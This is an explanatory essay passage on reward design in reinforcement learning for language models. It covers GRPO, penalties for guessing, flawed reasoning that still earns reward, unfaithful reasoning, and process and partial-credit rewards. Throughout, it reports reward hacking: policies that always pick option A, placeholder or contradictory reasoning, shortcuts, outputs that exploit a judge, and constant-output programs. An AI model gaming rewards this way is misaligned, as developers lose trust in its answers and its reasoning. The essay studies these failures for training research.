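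The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. After another 200 steps of training with shuffled options, some models recovered, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the exam questions. The researchers acknowledge that 50 questions is a small sample.

Shuffling the options from the start prevents this shortcut, but it doesn't remove patterns in the options themselves, such as the correct answer usually being the longest.

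### Making wrong answers cost something

The usual reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise gives a policy no incentive to write "I don't know" when it can't solve a question. Abstaining always earns 0, while guessing earns g on average and never less than 0.

Suppose a group of eight attempts contains one lucky guess, four wrong answers and three abstentions. GRPO gives the lucky guess an advantage of 2.65 and each of the other seven attempts −0.38, so it discourages abstaining as much as answering wrongly. If a wrong answer instead earns −1 and an abstention still earns 0, the advantages become 1.98 for the lucky guess, 0.54 for each abstention and −0.90 for each wrong answer.

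A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing only if it doesn't also apply to abstentions. Yu and colleagues used a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for anything else, which would include "I don't know". Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, these rewards produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −c and an abstention earns 0, a guess with probability g of being right earns g − (1 − g)c on average. Guessing therefore earns more than abstaining when g is greater than c/(1 + c). The penalty c must be at least 1/3 to remove the incentive for blind guessing among four options, at least 1 for true-or-false questions, and at least 1/9 for ten options. But a policy that can rule out one of four options guesses correctly 1/3 of the time, which raises the required penalty to 1/2. A developer who sets the penalty from the number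 of options will therefore tend to set it too low.

Rewarding abstention has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns r, guessing earns more on average than abstaining when g, the probability that the guess is correct, is greater than r. A reward of 1/4 for abstaining therefore sets the same threshold for guessing as a penalty of 1/3 for being wrong.

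Most experiments with such rewards concern factual questions rather than maths. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards quickly drove abstention almost to zero, whereas rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for correct answers, abstentions and errors preserved some of it. *TIAR* (2026) points out that these values set a fixed threshold, equivalent to c = 1 in the formula above, because answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the policy is right more than half the time.

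Penalties for wrong answers can also make a policy abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions because the policy can't yet answer the questions. Abstaining earns more than a wrong answer in these groups, so the policy abstains more and more. Eventually all the attempts in a group abstain, their rewards are equal, and learning stops before the policy has found correct answers.

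Several newer methods adjust the reward for abstaining to the policy's ability. *TIAR* gives an abstention the full reward of 1 if every attempted answer in the group was wrong, but 0 if half were right. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search for information, bases the reward on an estimate, made beforehand, of how likely the model is to answer each question correctly. It then changes the reward during training if the policy abstains too often or too rarely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the size of this reward controls a tradeoff between accuracy and avoiding made-up answers, so no single setting is best for every use.

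The theoretical paper *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives failures like the abstention trap and presents them as a caveat to proposals to penalise errors. Its remedy resembles a scheme in which the policy states its confidence along with its answer. That scheme rewards correct answers and penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong).

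In such a scheme, correctness has to carry more weight than confidence. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the confidence penalty has a weight of 2. A policy that has a 10% chance of being right and accurately states 10% confidence earns 0.1 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = −0.08 on average. It would earn more, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Allowing models to abstain can lower their accuracy even without training. Ren and colleagues gave three strong models instructions that discouraged shortcuts and allowed them to abstain. With the strictest instructions, the models abstained on 22.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Most of the lost correct answers had come from shortcuts, but correct answers without a detected shortcut also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models apparently abstained on some problems that they could have solved properly.

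### Why luck rarely wins at chess

Chess needs no such penalties, because random moves almost never beat a competent opponent. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves and half of the legal moves in each position avoid losing, which is a generous estimate. A player who moves at random would choose one of those moves every time in about one game in a trillion (0.5⁴⁰), and even those games could end in draws.

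A maths solution can require 40 correct steps, but a policy can skip them and guess the final answer. A chess player has to play the moves that lead to checkmate, and the opponent gets a chance to exploit every bad one.

In games, the opponent provides much of the protection against guessing. A random player wins as often as it loses against another random player, and AlphaZero's first training games were close to this. Careless moves stopped winning as its opponent improved. On a four-option question, however, a blind guess earns the reward a quarter of the time throughout training.

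## Does a right answer show sound reasoning?

A win at chess counts however strange the moves were, and that is enough for a program that is only meant to win. Developers who train a model on maths problems already have the answers, so they usually want the model to learn a method that will also work on new problems. A correct answer is evidence that the model has learned such a method, but not proof.

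Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a properly programmed game of Go allows only valid moves, whereas a language model can write a false step that a checker that examines only the final answer can't detect.

### Two mistakes that cancel

One of their examples is a solution to a 2024 AIME problem by Qwen2.5-32B, a language model not yet trained with verifiable rewards. Points A, B, C and D lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and form a rhombus whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than BD², the squared length of one diagonal, for every such rhombus. The answer is 480, because BD² can get as close to 480 as you like but is always larger.

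The model's solution goes as follows:

1. The diagonals of a rhombus cross at right angles, so ABCD is a square. (This is false, since the diagonals of every rhombus do that. If ABCD were a square, BD² would be 960.)
2. Call the diagonal a. A point on the hyperbola is then a/2 from the origin, at (a/2, a/2). (This is also false. That point is a/√2 from the origin.)
3. Putting the point into the equation gives a²/20 = 24, so a² = 480.

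The first mistake doubles the answer and the second halves it, so the solution would earn the full reward. Trying the method on similar problems might not expose the mistakes. If p and q replace 20 and 24, with p smaller than q, the correct method and this one both give 4pq/(q − p). But if a question asks for BD² when ABCD really is a square, the correct answer is 960 and this method still gives 480.

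In another problem, the model had to count the ways of colouring an octagon's corners red or blue so that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. It counted 8 too few patterns with two blue corners, 16 too few with three and 24 too many with four. These errors cancelled out, so it got the right total of 115. The model may have seen the answers to this competition in its earlier training, which would make such coincidences less surprising.

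### Why training might favour sound reasoning

Bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers, so a reward for correct answers should discourage it on average. Wen and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about GRPO. They call reasoning correct if it is accurate and complete. Let α be the chance that an attempt with correct reasoning gets the right answer, and β the chance that an attempt with incorrect reasoning does.

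Suppose α is 90%, β is 30%, and 20 out of 100 attempts at a problem are sound. The average reward is then 0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.494, which gives these advantages:

| Reasoning | Attempts | Right answers | Average reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20 | 18 | 0.9 | +0.97 |
| Unsound | 80 | 24 | 0.3 | −0.24 |

More generally, if a share p of attempts is sound and the rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantage is (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound attempts and −p(α − β)/σ for unsound ones. If α is greater than β, GRPO therefore makes sound reasoning more likely, even though the checker evaluates only the final answer.

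Rewarding right answers discourages unsound reasoning only on average. In the example, 24 of the 42 rewards go to unsound attempts, and each of these gets the same advantage, 1.18, as a sound attempt with the right answer. Training discourages unsound reasoning overall only because the other 56 unsound attempts fail and get an advantage of −0.85 each.

The theorem also rests on two assumptions, one of which is that the group of attempts is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their true values. The training recipe the researchers followed uses 16 attempts per question, so chance can easily favour unsound reasoning in a particular group, even if the effect evens out over many groups.

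The more important assumption is that α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, because a model may start with mistaken habits that happen to give right answers, and training would then reinforce them. The earlier experiment in which the correct option was always A is an extreme case, because careful reasoning could score no higher than always choosing A.

The theorem treats all unsound reasoning as one category, so even if α is greater than β, GRPO can still reinforce a particular shortcut. In the example above, a shortcut that works 60% of the time would beat the average of 42% and get an average advantage of +0.36. GRPO would reinforce it until the policy's overall success rate passed 60%. On a hard problem that the policy never solves soundly, it might have no method that works more often than the best shortcut.

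### Do flawed solutions disappear?

A model trained this way usually beats its original version when each gets one attempt per problem, but the original often catches up when each gets hundreds of attempts and needs only one right answer. Some researchers concluded that training only makes a model's existing good solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues objected that in hundreds of attempts, the original model will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

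They therefore counted an attempt as successful only if a language-model judge also rated its reasoning as sound. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on the maths problems with whole-number answers from *DAPO*. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model now stayed ahead for any number of attempts up to 1,024. The benefit was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and there was none on a set with many physics questions.

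The researchers also repeated the DAPO training. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the start and kept rising. But after 180 steps, the policy answered many of the easier training questions correctly on nearly every attempt, while a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. GRPO can't remove those flaws once every attempt in a group passes.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found less improvement in *FAPO*. They counted a solution as flawed if it reached the right answer but had at least one logically invalid step. In three models they tested before any further training, 20% to 40% of right answers came from flawed solutions. They then trained one of the three, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the DAPO problems. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers that came from flawed solutions stayed at about 30%.

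This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the share of *all* attempts that are sound. If accuracy rises from 40% to 70% while 30% of right answers still come from unsound reasoning, sound solutions rise from 28 to 49 per 100 attempts, as the theorem predicts, and right answers from unsound reasoning rise from 12 to 21. Assuming sound reasoning always gives the right answer, the success rate of unsound attempts, β, rises from 17% (12 of 72) to 41% (21 of 51). Wen and colleagues expected β to fall during training. A constant share of unsound reasoning among right answers suggests that the policy gets better both at reasoning soundly and at reaching right answers through unsound reasoning.

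Ding and colleagues tested the effect of these flawed solutions by giving them the same reward as wrong answers. The policy's score on the 2024 AIME rose more slowly at first than with the ordinary reward, but ended higher. They also found that flawed solutions were most common on problems that a model rarely got right. They describe such solutions as stepping stones early in training, when a flawed solution may be the best the policy can do and rewarding it helps the policy reach right answers. Later, when the policy could be learning from sound solutions, the same reward reinforces flawed reasoning.

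Their method, FAPO, gives 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a flawed one with the right answer and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group of eight with one sound solution, two flawed ones and five wrong answers, GRPO gives each flawed solution an advantage of +0.71. With five sound solutions, two flawed ones and one wrong answer, each flawed solution gets −0.71. FAPO therefore encourages flawed solutions while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions and discourages them once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, so nobody has to choose when to switch. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the share of flawed solutions and improved results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, an advanced science test.

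### Reasoning that doesn't produce the answer

A policy can also write reasoning that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use two measures to detect this.

The first is *causal importance*. The researchers cut the written reasoning short at many points and each time calculate how likely the model is to give its original answer if it must answer immediately. If that answer is about as likely before the reasoning as after it, the reasoning had little effect and the score is close to 0.

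The second is *sufficiency*. The researchers delete the final answer from the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer by following the remaining text, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks, including sudoku, sorting words and rotating grids of numbers. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. Llama 3.2-3B's reasoning for one type of number puzzle ended up as just "reasoning process here", placeholder text from the instructions.

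The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B again with instructions to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version did about 5 percentage points better on average than the one that wrote reasoning, but it did 18 points worse on the other tasks. Apparently, the policy could learn some tasks without written reasoning, and on those tasks the reward did nothing to keep the reasoning useful.

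On the hardest problems in the MATH competition set, however, training raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Across the 40 tasks, both measures reliably improved only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points. The models in this study had at most about 7 billion parameters and could write no more than 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The declines may therefore be weak evidence about larger models on problems that need long solutions.

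Neither measure tests whether reasoning is sound. The hyperbola solution would probably score high on sufficiency, because anyone who follows its steps will get 480.

The written reasoning can even contradict the answer. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, give an example in which the reasoning finds that X = −11 but the box contains 10, the correct answer. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text, and tested it on 2,500 questions with images. A language-model judge decided whether the reasoning supported the final answer:

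| | Before training | Reward for right answers | Added reward for better reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 49.0% | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| Right, but the reasoning doesn't support the answer | 1.7% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| Right, and the reasoning supports the answer | 47.3% | 47.4% | 54.7% |

The ordinary reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but almost all of the increase came from answers that the reasoning didn't support. Right answers with supporting reasoning peaked at about 51% after 20 to 30 steps and then declined. In the last column, another model ranked the right answers to each question by the quality of their reasoning, and higher-ranked answers received a larger reward. The training data and procedure were otherwise the same, so the ordinary reward probably caused the mismatch between answers and reasoning.

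The training questions also matter. When Jia and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, its accuracy on the image questions rose from 49.1% to 52.0%, and unsupported right answers fell from 1.9% to 1.2%. This training also used only an answer-based reward, so answer-based rewards don't always increase the mismatch.

About 80% of the test questions were multiple-choice. The model often worked out one answer to these and then chose a different option, sometimes the one nearest to its result. With so few options, such a choice is often right by luck.

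### Shortcuts without a wrong step

A solution can skip the intended reasoning without stating anything false. Ren and colleagues, who audited shortcuts on science questions, describe a physics problem in which the solver is supposed to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope from the law of elasticity. One model got stuck, correctly recalled that the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification.

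The judges in this study flagged 8.2% to 44.1% of right answers as shortcuts, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest share and GPT-4.1, a much weaker model, had the highest. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the judges flagged 2.2% on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions.

Looking for incorrect steps is a poor way to find these shortcuts. Ren and colleagues had a model check each step of 226 solutions with right answers. The model found no error in 14.7% of the solutions with shortcuts, but found errors, usually minor slips, in 53% of those without.

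Whether a shortcut matters depends on what the answer is for. The search for six consecutive primes described earlier would probably work on another product of the same kind, so someone who only needed the primes could rely on it. But an examiner couldn't conclude from it that the model could do the intended number theory.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that training with verifiable rewards encourages shortcuts, because guessing earns more reward than giving up. They say that a controlled training experiment should test this.

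Their comparison of successive models gives it little support. The flagged share fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. Developers changed many things between versions, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the reward.

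### Who judged the reasoning?

All of these studies relied on language models for at least some of their judgements:

| Study | Judge | What it assessed | Evidence about its reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, three times per solution | Errors and gaps in the reasoning | Researchers checked difficult cases by hand |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Invalid steps | Researchers studied flagged cases by hand |
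| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, for sufficiency only | Whether the text determines an answer | Scores from GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation of 0.97 with its scores |
| Jia and colleagues | A language model | Whether the reasoning supports the answer | Researchers inspected cases by hand |
| Ren and colleagues | Panel of three models | Shortcuts at essential steps | 75.4% agreement with human experts |

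Wen and colleagues had the judge read each solution three times because its verdicts sometimes changed. If it wrongly accepted 20% of flawed solutions, and its mistakes were independent, it would accept 0.8% of them all three times. But a model that misses a subtle error once will probably miss it again, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller.

Ding and colleagues found that many judge models flag too much, including trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions. If Qwen3-32B does this too, the 20% to 40% range is too high. Still, penalising the solutions it flagged improved the policy's competition results, which would be unlikely if most of the flags were meaningless.

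The judge in the image study sometimes wrongly reported a mismatch when the answer options appeared only in the picture, or when the model revised its conclusion late in a solution. These errors affect the measured level of mismatch more than its rise during training, unless the model also began to revise its conclusions more often.

Ren and colleagues provide the most detailed check. Experts with PhDs in the relevant subjects labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution. Judged against these labels, the panel missed 40 of the 103 shortcuts the experts identified and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 other solutions, so about a third of its flags (32 of 95) were wrong.

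The researchers treat their shortcut rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it falsely reported. With these error rates, though, misses outnumber false alarms only if more than about 30% of solutions contain shortcuts. The panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so its error rates probably vary with difficulty. That makes it hard to tell whether the lower figures for individual models are too high or too low.

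Rule-based checkers are rarely wrong when they accept a final answer, but a developer who wants to reward sound reasoning currently has to use a far less accurate judge.

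## What is lost when reward is only pass or fail?

AlphaZero got no partial credit either, since a narrow loss scored the same −1 as a heavy one. So a reward with only two or three values can be enough to train a very strong player. But AlphaZero had other sources of guidance that common GRPO training lacks.

### How AlphaZero managed without partial credit

The network's estimate of the final result from each position was one source of guidance. Suppose the estimate is +0.3 before a move and −0.5 after the opponent's reply. The game hasn't produced a reward yet, but the drop shows roughly where it went wrong. Training on one lucky win after a blunder wrongly raises the estimate for that position, but similar positions come up in many other games, and most of those end in defeat, so training on them lowers the estimate again.

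The search uses these estimates to set a target probability for each move. In each simulated continuation, Silver and colleagues' program favours moves that the network gives a high probability, that it has seldom tried, and that have led to positions with good estimates. If 600 of the 800 continuations start with one move, that move can get a target probability of 75%, and training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the target. The game's result directly trains only the value estimate, so a program that blunders and still wins doesn't learn to repeat the blunder, as long as the search rated the move as bad.

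AlphaZero always has an opponent of its own strength, because both sides use the latest version of the network. Every game that isn't a draw produces one win and one loss, however weak the players are. A beginner who only played Stockfish would lose every game, so the results wouldn't show which moves were better.

GRPO, as commonly used, doesn't estimate the value of a half-finished solution. The group's average reward estimates the chance of success at the start of the problem, but that estimate isn't updated as the policy writes the solution. The training also doesn't search over next steps, since the policy writes each solution in full before the checker scores it. And the problems don't get easier when the policy is weak.

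*DeepSeek-R1* describes an unsuccessful attempt to add search. DeepSeek's developers had a model divide its answers into tagged steps and used a value model to guide a search over them. They then trained both models on the questions and answers that the search produced, and repeated the process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), one reason it failed was that a value model precise enough to guide the search is hard to train, so the system couldn't keep improving itself as AlphaZero did. A language model also has far more choices at each step, typically picking each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, compared with 362 possible moves in Go.

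### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of N attempts contains both outcomes with probability 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ, a formula from Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*. It gives these results:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of 8 with both outcomes | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
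|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

At a 1% success rate, every attempt fails in about 92 of 100 groups of eight, so the policy learns nothing from roughly 740 of its 800 attempts. At a 50% success rate, fewer than one group in 100 is wasted.

Developers can approximate AlphaZero's evenly matched games by choosing problems of suitable difficulty. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had the policy attempt each problem four times and kept only problems whose success rate fell within a middle range. This filtering made training much steadier, but it doesn't help with problems that are still too hard, because it discards them.

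Larger groups of attempts help with hard problems, but they take more compute, and a group with mixed results can still miss a rare correct method. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, and one attempt in twenty uses an unusual correct method. A group of eight attempts has a 66% chance of containing both passes and failures but no example of the unusual method. Training then reinforces the common solutions, and the unusual one may become rarer. The chance of getting such a group is 45% with two attempts, because both often get the same result and so give no training signal, and 19% with 32 attempts, because most groups that large include the unusual method.

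A pass-or-fail reward is the same for every correct solution, so it can't keep the model from losing rare ones during training. Plyusov and colleagues reduce this loss by shrinking the advantages in groups where most attempts succeed. With Qwen2.5-7B and groups of eight attempts, this raised the average share of maths problems the trained model solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%.

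### The near miss and the empty file

When only passing every test earns a reward, a program that passes nine of ten tests earns 0, the same as an empty file. If a group contains one such program and seven empty files, every advantage is zero, so training on that group does not make the policy more likely to write programs like the one that nearly worked.

A nearly correct program can even be penalized if another attempt succeeds. Suppose one program passes all ten tests, one passes nine, and six are empty files. GRPO gives the successful program an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each, so it discourages the nearly correct program as much as the empty files.

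Andrej Karpathy made a related complaint in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He imagined a policy that attempts one maths problem a hundred times and gets three right answers. Training then makes every token in those three solutions more likely, including any wrong turns the policy took before finding the answer. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt produces a single number that training applies to the whole attempt. A person who had solved the problem would work out afterwards which parts had gone well. Karpathy called reinforcement learning "terrible", but he thought the earlier method of imitating people was much worse.

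His praise of verifiable rewards later that year is consistent with this, because a reward can be hard to exploit and still carry little information. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit, when both outcomes are equally likely. At a 1% success rate, the average is 0.08 bits per attempt, though each solution may run to thousands of tokens.

Training tends to remove wrong turns over many attempts. Suppose half of a policy's solutions include a detour, and 30% of those succeed, compared with 50% of the rest. Solutions with the detour then get an average advantage of −0.20 and the others get +0.20, so the detour gradually disappears. But in a group with four solutions of each kind, there is a 17% chance that the ones with the detour succeed more often, and the update then makes the detour more likely. Karpathy called this problem noise. More attempts reduce it but take more compute.

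### Paying for each test passed

In programming, the obvious remedy is to set the reward to the fraction of tests a program passes. A program that passes 90% of the tests then earns 0.9, and an empty file earns 0.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards with everything else held constant. They trained three models on about 3,500 programming problems for 768 steps, with 64 problems in each step and 16 attempts per problem. As well as GRPO, they used a similar method, RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the average share of test problems that the trained models solved by passing every test:

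| Model and method | One attempt, pass or fail | One attempt, fraction | Best of 16 attempts, pass or fail | Best of 16 attempts, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

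With GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster at first from fractional rewards than from pass-or-fail rewards, but the advantage faded. Fractional rewards also didn't help it solve many new problems. The two GRPO-trained versions of the model, one for each type of reward, agreed on 97% of the training problems, with both solving 2,650 and both failing 774. When given 16 attempts, models trained on fractional rewards did worse than those trained on pass-or-fail rewards in all four comparisons, by about two percentage points.

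More elaborate versions did no better. Li and colleagues tried giving harder tests more weight, an idea from Xiaomi's MiMo model. They also tried giving fractional rewards for the first 256 steps and then switching to pass or fail. With one attempt, these versions scored 40.4% and 40.6%, compared with 40.6% for pass or fail throughout.

The fractions did vary, with at least three different values in 77.5% of the groups that produced any signal. To find out why this didn't help, the researchers took 392 problems on which a whole group had failed and obtained a correct program for each from a stronger model. They measured whether one update from the failed attempts would make the correct program more likely. The update made almost no difference. When they added a rewritten copy of the correct program to the group, the update clearly helped under either reward.

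In one of the problems, each entry of the output grid must be the product of all the *other* numbers in the original grid, modulo 12345. One program multiplied everything together and then divided by each number in turn. The product grew so large that the program ran out of time, but by then it had passed 84% of the tests. Another program used a more promising method with a mistake in it and passed fewer. The fraction of tests passed was therefore higher for the program that had to be rewritten than for the one that needed a small repair.

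Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into those that were nearly correct and those that took a wrong approach. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 groups, and in 116 of those, the best program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best nearly correct one. In 57.4% of all 392 groups, at least one program with a wrong approach got a positive advantage while a nearly correct one got a negative advantage. The updates from these programs then pushed in opposite directions and partly cancelled. The labels come from a language model, but the direct measurement of the updates doesn't depend on them.

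GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably adds to the problem. In a group of one partly working program and seven empty files, the partly working program gets an advantage of 2.65 whether it passes nine tests or one, the same as a lone correct program would get. Li and colleagues suggest this may also be why the early gains were smaller with RLOO.

The comparison covers only models of up to about 7 billion parameters and counts only perfect programs as successes. It doesn't show that partial credit is useless when a partly working program has some value.

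### Rewarding the steps

*Process rewards* give credit to individual steps, which would address Karpathy's complaint more directly. Paying people to mark every step is too expensive for training on this scale, so researchers have looked for ways to calculate these rewards from final answers.

PRIME, a method proposed by Cui and colleagues, trains a second language model, the judge, to distinguish passing attempts from failing ones. The judge starts as a copy of the policy. Its score for an attempt is β log(πφ/πref), where πφ and πref are the probabilities that the judge and an unchanged reference model assign to the text, and β is a small constant. Because the log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, the score splits into a score for each token. If the judge assigns a token a probability of 40% and the reference model assigns it 20%, then with β = 0.05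 the token's score is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035.

In each round of training, the policy attempts some problems, the checker marks the final answers, and the judge learns from these marks. A token's advantage then combines the judge's scores from that token onwards with the ordinary reward for the final result. After 240 steps of training, the average scores on seven maths and programming tests were:

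| Training method | Final result only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| REINFORCE (a simpler method) | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |

With RLOO, PRIME also reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps. The improvement with GRPO is less certain because more than half of it comes from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, or two more correct answers out of 30.

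The judge has to be updated as the policy changes. When Cui and colleagues trained it in advance and then froze it, its accuracy on the policy's attempts fell steadily, because the policy had begun producing kinds of text that the judge hadn't been trained to assess. A judge trained alongside the policy became more accurate.

The experiments also tested value estimates closer to AlphaZero's, but these alone evidently didn't reproduce its success. PPO, whose value network estimates the chance of success as a solution develops, did no better than REINFORCE, which has no such network. When the PRIME judge supplied the estimates instead, the average rose only to 36.6%, compared with 39.4% when PPO used the judge's scores as rewards.

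In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) reward each step of a solution according to how it changes the chance of success. Another model, the *prover*, continues the solution from before the step and from after it, and the reward is the change in how often it gets the right answer. A step that raises the prover's success rate from 30% to 50% earns +0.20. One that lowers it from 60% to 55% earns −0.05, even though the prover is then more likely to succeed than it is after the first step.

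The choice of prover, the model that tries to finish the solution after each step, matters. In one example, the problem is to find x and y when 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second is a good step because it gives x = 1 immediately, while claiming that 10x + 9y = 25 is a bad step. A very strong prover notices the error and solves the problem after either step, and a very weak prover fails after either step, so with both provers the two steps earn 0. A useful prover succeeds after the good step and fails after the bad one.

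The policy isn't useful as its own prover. Setlur and colleagues show that rewarding the policy for its own progress leads to the same update as rewarding only the final result. This fits the calculation about detours, in which the final result already credits each step, on average, for its effect on the policy's chance of success. A different prover provides information that isn't in the policy's own results.

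Continuing every solution many times would be too slow, so the researchers trained a judge to predict the prover's progress. They tested it with two versions of Google's Gemma model, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the smaller one was the best prover for both. Adding the judge's scores to the reward for the final result raised accuracy by more than 7%, and the models needed about a sixth as much training to match the accuracy they reached with the final-result reward alone. Earlier automatic process rewards had raised accuracy by only 1–2%.

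The method also gives credit for a good first step even if the policy later makes a mistake and gets the final answer wrong, so the policy can still learn from a group in which every attempt fails.

### Marking against a rubric

Teachers often give partial credit with a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each. A rubric for the sum-of-primes problem could give two points for listing the right primes and one for adding them correctly. A solution that lists all eight primes but adds them up to 76 would get two of the three points.

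For most tasks, a language model has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, which brings back the weaknesses of language-model judges. Karpathy told Patel about a training run that collapsed like the ones described earlier. The judge gave full marks to solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Karpathy said developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the new judge will have other weaknesses. He thought training against such a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

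PRIME is a partial counterexample. Cui and colleagues trained with it for 592 steps, and test scores rose throughout. But they kept updating their judge on the policy's latest attempts, and a rule-based checker still scored the final results.

DeepSeek's developers decided against process rewards because a single step in general reasoning is hard to define, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and they believed the policy would inevitably exploit a model that judges steps. Retraining that model to keep up with the policy would take more computation and complicate training. They did find such models useful for choosing the best of several finished answers. Cui and colleagues add that a wrong step can be useful if it rules out an approach, so even a model that judged correctness perfectly might discourage good exploration.

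The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that adding up step rewards can make a judge's errors worse. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, and a judge mistakenly gives +0.2 to the sentence "Let me check that again." A policy that writes the sentence ten times earns +2, twice the reward for a correct answer.

### Why credit for easy parts can backfire

Partial credit can reward the wrong program even when the judge is accurate. If a problem has a yes-or-no answer and the correct answer is "no" in seven of its ten tests, a program that always prints "no" earns 0.7 under a fractional reward, though it has made no progress on the problem. A genuine attempt that crashes earns 0, so GRPO would favour the program that ignores its input.

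*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark of 69 long programming projects. One involves arranging the elements of a web page according to CSS, the language that describes a page's appearance. Each element has several layout values, and for most elements one of them should be "display: block". To prevent a program from passing by always outputting "display: block", the checker credits an element only if all its layout values are right.

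Suppose each correct value earned separate credit, and a page had 100 elements with five values each. If "display: block" were right for 80 elements, an output that gave it for every element would earn 16% of the credit (80 of 500 values) without laying out anything.

In other projects in the benchmark, the model has to speed up slow but correct software. The reward is the product of two scores, one for keeping the output correct and one for reaching the required speed, and each score is either 0 or 1. A model that leaves the software unchanged therefore earns nothing, whereas it would earn half the reward if the scores were averaged.

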